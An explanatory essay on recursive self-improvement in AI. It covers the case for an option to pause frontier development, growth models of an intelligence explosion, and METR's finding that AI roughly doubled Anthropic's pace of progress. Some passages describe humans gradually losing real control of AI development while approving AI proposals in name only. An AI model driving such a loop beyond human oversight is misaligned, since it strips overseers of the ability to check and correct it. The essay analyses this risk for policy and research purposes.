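# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the case for keeping the option to pause

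## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. For sixty years it was mostly a thought experiment. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, argued in *When AI builds itself* that it had come close enough to warrant preparations. In the paper, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now does of the work of its own development. They concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that social institutions and alignment research could keep up. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

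Favaro and Clark claimed less than some readers thought. They wrote that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that this outcome was not inevitable. They also did not offer to pause alone, because they thought a pause by one company would do little more than change who was in the lead. Anthropic's willingness to pause depended on other developers doing the same in a way that outsiders could check. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", which goes much further than wanting the option to pause.

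### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that determine how a program turns an input into an output. Developers set those numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed the network an enormous quantity of text, computer code and images and have it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, and the resulting network encodes a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the network then attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, which may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model, scores each attempt. Training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely in future attempts.

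Around these stages, developers run experiments, mostly on small models, to find out which data, network designs and training recipes are worth trying in a full-size run, which is too expensive to base on guesswork. They also test the finished model, and often unfinished versions, for capabilities, dangerous skills and misbehaviour. All of this uses compute, the processing power used to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an explainer from September 2025, describes much of the labour as painstaking and iterative, with people adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs.

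AI now has a part in every one of these steps. In pretraining, models write software and generate artificial training data, and Google uses AI to arrange the components on its own chips, according to Infobae's *Las 5 maneras en que la inteligencia artificial impulsa su propio desarrollo* (2025), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In reinforcement learning, models can do the grading. Favaro and Clark report that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified well. In evaluation, Anthropic has used Claude to judge whether other Claude sessions succeeded, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they are merged.

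People still make most of the choices about which problem to work on, which result to trust, and when to give up on an approach. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, according to CNA's November 2026 report, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Handing this engineering and research over to AI systems is usually called AI research automation. Its effect on the people who remain is called uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of a researcher or a team. A team with an uplift of two gets twice as much done as it would without AI.

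### Degrees of self-improvement

The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed arrangement in which AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together produce the next system, so the operation improves as a whole.

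AI can do more or less of the work in such an operation. At the low end, a person decides each step and the model supplies a piece, as when engineers in 2023 copied short snippets out of a chatbot. Further along, a person sets a goal and leaves the method to the model, which is how Favaro and Clark describe engineering at Anthropic today. AI can also run the experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would also choose the questions, train their successor and decide whether it is good enough to take over, generation after generation, without human direction. Anthropic's timeline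 lists the date for this stage as "20XX?".

A larger AI share of the work does not always mean stronger feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the feedback mathematically, allows for a highly closed loop with many people still in it, so long as they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that growing AI participation does not demonstrate a sustained process, because a better component need not make the system better at research. The scheme of Duan and colleagues, set out in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), therefore separates two achievements. The first is that a system changes the way it improves itself and passes the change on to its successors. The second is that those successors are demonstrably better, on comparable budgets and under independent assessment.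 Whether such gains reliably accumulate over generations is still an open question.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes bounded self-refinement, such as a model revising its own outputs, as an established industrial practice whose gains level off. According to the survey, open-ended improvement is still limited on every measurable dimension: by the need for an outside check on what is correct, by the degradation that can occur when models learn from their own output, and by compute.

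Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, made a simpler distinction in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. Weak recursion means that a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more railway. He considers this the historical norm. Strong recursion means that a technology plans and builds its successor autonomously, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. Even humans don't qualify, because parents pass on knowledge but do not design better brains for their children. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI and almost none of strong recursion. Clark does not claim that strong recursion has arrived either, though he expects it soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that he put the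 chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 per cent. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI's statement that "We also see early signs of recursive self-improvement", which is hard to interpret without Ball's distinction.

Older writing uses "weak" and "strong" differently. In the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, "weak" systems tune their performance within a fixed method and run into diminishing returns, while "strong" systems get better at improving. So a laboratory where people direct ever better AI research tools is weak in Ball's sense and arguably strong in Yampolskiy's. Ball's usage suits policy questions better because it depends on whether people stay in charge, which a law can require, unlike diminishing returns.

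### A compiler and a coding model

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. Suppose they add an optimisation that makes compiled programs run faster. The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler that produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old one made it. When this new compiler translates the same source again, the resulting compiler is fast as well. A third pass normally changes nothing. The compiler has literally improved itself, but the improvement stopped almost immediately because programmers have to devise the next optimisation. The faster compiler saves them a little time on the next version, so this is a mild form of weak recursion.

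Anthropic reports that people there choose the goals while Claude writes most of the code, more than 80 per cent of what was merged as of May 2026. This is weak recursion by Ball's definition, but nobody defines full recursive self-improvement so broadly that it would qualify. The percentage doesn't show how strong the loop is, because that depends on what the code does. Code for a billing page does nothing for the next model, whereas code that lets researchers run ten experiments in the time of one helps a great deal. Evidence of a loop would be successor models that arrive sooner or turn out better than they would have otherwise.

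Unlike a compiler, each new model may be able to do work that the last one could not, so the process need not stop after one round, and the human share of the work can keep shrinking. At some point people might set the goals in name only, approving whatever the system proposes because they cannot read it fast enough. Favaro and Clark say that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Ball's two categories handle this middle ground badly. He insists that people remain in control "not just in name but in actual fact", but a company could lose actual control gradually, with no clear point at which the change occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a better rule, which is that anyone who calls a process autonomous should specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

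### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of recursive self-improvement predates the AI industry. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published in the series *Advances in Computers*. The paper was based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Its best-known passage, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the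 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Because Favaro and Clark begin with machines that do part of the job, rather than with Good's machine that is better than everybody at everything, they have to explain what happens when some steps speed up and others do not. Good also drew a very different practical lesson. He opened his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he favoured hurrying. Later writers worried about the speed itself. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would assess dangerous capabilities, warned in a passage that Transformer quotes that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

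### Pausing and pacing

In this debate, a pause is a temporary halt to a defined part of frontier development, such as large training runs, while existing models stay in use. The option to pause is the technical, legal and diplomatic means to do this, put in place before anyone decides to use them. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, explains that he did not mean a halt to training.

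One way to pace development is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which nobody may use a new model to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November that Anthropic would adopt a waiting period of 14 days, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90. Another is a checkpoint, a capability level that a developer may go beyond only after producing specified safety evidence. Any agreement between rivals also requires verification, a way for one party to confirm that another is keeping to an agreed limit. A pause can backfire through overhang, in which unused compute or ideas pile up during the pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

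### The six premises

Favaro and Clark did not number their steps, but their case comes to this:

1. AI systems that do AI research can speed up the growth of AI capabilities.
2. This is beginning to happen.
3. Alignment research and social institutions will not speed up equally.
4. Extra time would reduce the risk.
5. Developers and governments must build the means to pause in advance.
6. Developers in several countries can coordinate a pause and check that the others are keeping to it.

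Therefore they should build the option to pause now.

The claims about acceleration, premises 1 and 2, do not require strong recursion. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on it. A company hands coding and experiments to its model, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and each round leaves less time to check the new model before it starts helping to build the one after it. Ball largely accepts this but objects to banning the practice. He thinks weak recursion could raise frontier capabilities faster than ever before over the coming year or so. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

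Other critics are less impressed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code suggests a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". That was in June, months before METR published. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If this objection to Good's endpoint is right, the stakes are lower, but development could still move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

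Premise 3 is that safety work and institutions will advance more slowly than AI capabilities. But AI can help with both alignment and capabilities research, and Ball argues that AI safety would be far harder to achieve, perhaps impossible, without AI's help. The premise therefore holds only if AI speeds up alignment research less than capabilities research, or if it helps legislatures too little for them to keep up. To illustrate how slowly legislatures move, Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* who try to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

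Extra time reduces risk only if people use it well, so premise 4 is partly a prediction about how people will behave. Amodei argued in September that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. The case for building the means to pause in advance is based on experience with arms control. Favaro and Clark observe that verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, and they consider training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos.

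The conclusion is that the option to pause should exist, not that a pause should happen, so it can hold even if premises 1 to 4 are in considerable doubt. Someone who finds them only fairly likely can still want the option, as long as building it is a small burden compared with the harm it might avert. Doubt about coordination, premise 6, weakens the argument more, because an option that nobody can exercise is useless. Giansiracusa calls a slowdown "literally impossible". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes a 30 November post in which Amodei himself wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" is reasonably consistent with the June claim, because people can want an option and hope never to use it. "Infeasible" is harder to reconcile with it, unless Amodei meant that a pause is infeasible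 today but could become feasible once the means exist.

In June, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused Anthropic of promoting discussion of a pause it has no intention of making, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reported. He also linked the proposal to the company's coming stock-market listing. Even if he is right about the motive, the argument's premises could still be true. But much of the evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

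## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

Few people dispute that AI tools speed up research. AI research also improves those tools, so the pace of progress could keep rising instead of increasing once and then staying constant. Whether it does depends on how much extra research a better model can do and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Economists model this with a one-line equation, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into it.

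### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings can come even faster. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

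The general version builds on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of the software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, a team whose software has become twice as good improves it at half the percentage rate.

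As long as people do the research, L grows through hiring. Now let AI do all of it, on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research, so L grows in proportion to A, and A can take its place in the formula:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time and growth is exponential.

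Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace of software progress in early 2025. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the one before if r is 1.5, and 1.23 times as long if r is 0.7. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.0, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5 | about 20 months |
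| 1 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6.0, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | about 15 years |

The ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 1 and β is two thirds, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. Eth and Davidson's figures assume a λ of 1, so at r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, compared with 23 per cent in the table.

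Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this undercuts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, because r could be below 1 even if machines can design better machines.

However, an r below 1 isn't especially reassuring. When AI first becomes able to do all of the research, a company could run a huge number of AI researchers, and Eth and Davidson think software might then double in a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Systems that could already do AI research by themselves would then have improved about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

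### Infinite progress in 20 months

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total. Taken literally, this means the software becomes infinitely good before the end of the second year. The tenth doubling ends after 19.8 months, and the next ten together take 19 days. The fortieth takes 21 seconds, and neither people nor AI systems train and test a new model that fast.

The formula produces an infinity because it sets no minimum length for a research cycle and no upper limit on software quality. β stays the same however good the software becomes, so diminishing returns can slow growth but never end it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the infinity as a by-product of the simple power law, and predicts that every way of shortening the research cycle will run into some minimum time.

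The time research takes would probably limit progress well before a lack of ideas did. In the example, the seventh doubling begins after about 18 months, when the software is 64 times as good as at the start, and is the first to take less than a month. At present, a frontier training run alone can take several months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes an explosion in phases. Human researchers set the pace at first, growth rates rise as AI takes over, and growth then settles at a new exponential rate set by machines. That rate could be very high. If the doubling time fell to a month and no further, software would improve about 4,000-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the start.

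Eventually r has to fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should lie just above human ability. People were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, which hardly suggests that they are close to the maximum. *From AGI to ASI* is more cautious and treats the point where frictions set in as unknown.

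### Amdahl's law

In the model so far, AI does all of the research. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow parts of a job limit how much is gained by speeding up the others. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with nine spent on work that AI can do ten times faster and one on work that it cannot speed up. The nine weeks shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 1.9 weeks, which is 5.3 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI the project would take a week, so it can never go more than ten times faster. The same limit applies to any process with a slow step, including lawmaking.

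In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson described an extreme form of this view, in which no amount of cognitive labour could more than double or triple the pace of AI progress. By Amdahl's formula, this would mean that AI cannot speed up work that takes a third to a half of today's research time. That could be true in a laboratory where people insist on approving every step, but it is harder to believe about the research itself, unless waiting for experiments takes up much of the time.

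The ceiling that Amdahl's law puts on research speed also rises if the slow share of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the slow share as research tasks that only people can do, and assumes it shrinks as AI improves. In this model, long-run research capacity grows at the slower of two rates: the growth of effective compute (compute adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it) and the rate at which the ceiling rises as the human share shrinks. If the human share halves every time the software doubles in quality, the ceiling doubles too, and the loop can continue. If the human share stops shrinking at 5 per cent, research can never go more than 20 times faster than it does with people alone, however many AI researchers a company runs.

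A similar problem exists within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose computation is split between two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Improving that process produces a spurt of growth, which stalls once the other accounts for nearly all of the computation. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a piece of low-level code already uses a chip at half of its theoretical speed, even a perfect programmer can only make it twice as fast.

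### Chips for experiments

Davidson considered the shortage of compute for experiments the strongest objection to a software explosion, though not a decisive one. Machine learning is an experimental subject, so even a million AI researchers with brilliant ideas would have to wait for chips to test them on, and the researchers themselves would need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments.

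How much a shortage of compute slows progress depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more or better researchers, but when σ is zero, it needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, so compute need not hold up an intelligence explosion. The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its estimate of σ is about zero. Their data on research compute and wages were thin, but the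 gap between the two estimates has more to do with whether researchers have to test new ideas at full scale.

Eth and Davidson think AI research can often avoid being held back by limited compute. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments to large models. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. With plenty of AI labour, a laboratory could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. It could also work on improvements that need few chips, such as better prompts or better "scaffolding", the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps.

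These are good replies if ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, but the evidence for that is not encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, which found that algorithmic progress in pretraining was worth a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If many of the best ideas help only in very large models, a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of ways to use its discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation: researchers looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected to have ever more compute. With a fixed supply, they might look for different ideas and find them. I think this is possible but untested.

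The number of chips will grow, because better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips. This helps the case for acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, this economic loop and the research loop can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The economic loop is slower because somebody has to build the factories and data centres, and power or capital may run short. Local opposition can also stop construction. The paper cites a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

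### Waiting for the next model

New ideas for pretraining only help once a company has trained a model that uses them. If training takes three months every time, AIs doing research could come up with a year's worth of ideas in a week and still have to wait three months for the next model.

Davidson answers that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If its researchers had made training 10,000 times more efficient, a three-month run would capture the whole gain. A one-month run would still give a 3,333-fold improvement, and the next round could start two months earlier. When progress is fast, the earlier start matters more than the last factor of three. Many improvements also need no fresh pretraining. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of additional training, often takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and changes to prompts or scaffolding may require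 no training.

Shortening training runs works best when efficiency gains are already large. A company that improves its training efficiency by a factor of three between models can't shorten its runs much, because a run a third as long would produce a model no better than the last. Long training runs would therefore delay the start of an intelligence explosion more than they would slow one already under way, at least until the company could not shorten its runs any further. Eth and Davidson likewise conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

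### Low-hanging fruit

The model already includes diminishing returns, as β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of gains that AI developers can make only once, such as removing duplicated training text and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. An objection based on diminishing returns therefore has to be that β is higher than optimists assume, or that it will rise once AI searches for the improvements.

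*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. Both researchers work at METR, which has run an experiment that fits this picture. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which contributors had made training 33 times faster over 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, and that they spent most of the time on ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues describe cheap early gains, then a plateau after a few thousand dollars.

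The experiment shows that getting more work from the same model soon stops helping, at least on a problem where people have already found most of the easy improvements. The feedback loop depends mainly on whether the next model can find harder ones. Cunningham and colleagues treat the amount of work and the model's ability separately in their mathematics. The plateau weakens the feedback from running more AI researchers, but not the feedback from building better ones.

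### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. r is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

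Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, most of them from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For computer vision, Epoch measured how much the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy fell each year, and estimated research effort from the number of researchers in the field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
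| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it is the closest to today's frontier systems. They then adjust upwards to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and abilities that earlier systems didn't have. Finally, they adjust downwards to between 0.5 and 2, because compute was growing throughout the historical period and the model holds it fixed.

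That last step matters most. If some of the past improvement came from having more chips to experiment with, dividing all of it by the growth in researchers gives them too much credit and makes r too high, by an unknown amount. The final range reflects two authors' judgement and allows for progress that either fades or explodes. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had the same difficulty in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch. Their estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models all had wide margins around the threshold of 1, which they attributed to poor data about both the inputs and the outputs of research. They want laboratories to run experiments, because more analysis of the same history is unlikely to narrow the range much.

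The evidence behind estimates of the overall speed-up is even weaker. In 2023 Davidson saw a real possibility that AI would make software progress ten times faster once it could do all the research, which would fit the progress from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4 into one year. He and Thomas Houlden later built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. A reader on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and that the formal presentation could be mistaken for evidence. The complaint seems fair, though the model is still useful for working out what follows from a given guess. Respondents to an August 2025 METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, thought even a much smaller acceleration unlikely. Experts put the chance that effective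 compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8 per cent.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Eth and Davidson study what happens after AI can do all of the research. Nine economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham instead study the partly automated research of 2026. They test for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

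In this analysis, the loop has three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has a strength, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1 per cent. The loop sustains itself if the three strengths multiply to more than 1.

The strength of the first link is r. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and research staff and compute for experiments have too, so r is about 1. For the second link, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The paper estimates that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would therefore have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about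 15 per cent per point.

Hardly any data exist for the third link. Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, and the evidence did not clearly show any uplift. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift from another new model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of around tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, although they appear to be getting stronger.

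The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But 9 per cent is an average over a period that began when AI agents were of little use, and the latest point may have been worth more than the first. The conclusion is also very sensitive to r. They use an estimate of threefold annual progress that covers only pretraining, but their own table of evidence includes an estimate of tenfold progress for the whole process of making a model. Using that figure raises r to about 2 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. An error in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold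 a year without a matching rise in progress, r is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent.

In a July 2026 note for METR about an earlier version of the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calculation's calibration "very loose" and said it was meant as a first draft. They also wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. If AI doubles a research team's output, the team's algorithms improve faster from then on than they otherwise would, even if r is well below 1 and the advantage gradually shrinks. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. Premise 1 of the argument for an option to pause is also compatible with it, because the premise requires AI to speed up progress but not to do so without limit.

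The acceleration might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at messier work. Economic statistics would then give poor warning of the acceleration. Better evidence would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

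## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

METR obtained much of this information from one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. This is the best evidence yet for premise 2, that AI has begun to speed up AI development. But most of the evidence that convinced METR is secret, and other measurements of how much AI helps people work range from a twelvefold gain to a small loss.

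### METR's access

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic showed it. METR saw test results for unreleased models, records of how much more efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, and figures for training compute. It also saw how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, which employees had contributed to which advances, and how much each team thought AI was helping. About 15 key employees gave interviews, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. Two Anthropic researchers gathered data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, so it had expert help but did not work independently of Anthropic.

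In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they do. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR explains these terms in the report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German.

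Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded much the same in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

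### Twice as fast

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both combine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time, and the line is 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year Anthropic made about as much progress on this index as it had in the previous two.

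METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the secret evidence, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the earlier interval because it covers the possibility that the line is a poor guide to progress, as well as the statistical uncertainty about how much steeper the line became. Most of the METR staff on the project, but not all, came to believe in the doubling.

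METR had not expected to find a marked acceleration. It assumed that, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on ever more compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Three unreleased Anthropic models helped change its view. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes that model's tests and risks, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

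METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster progress since October 2025. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before then, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had sped up too.

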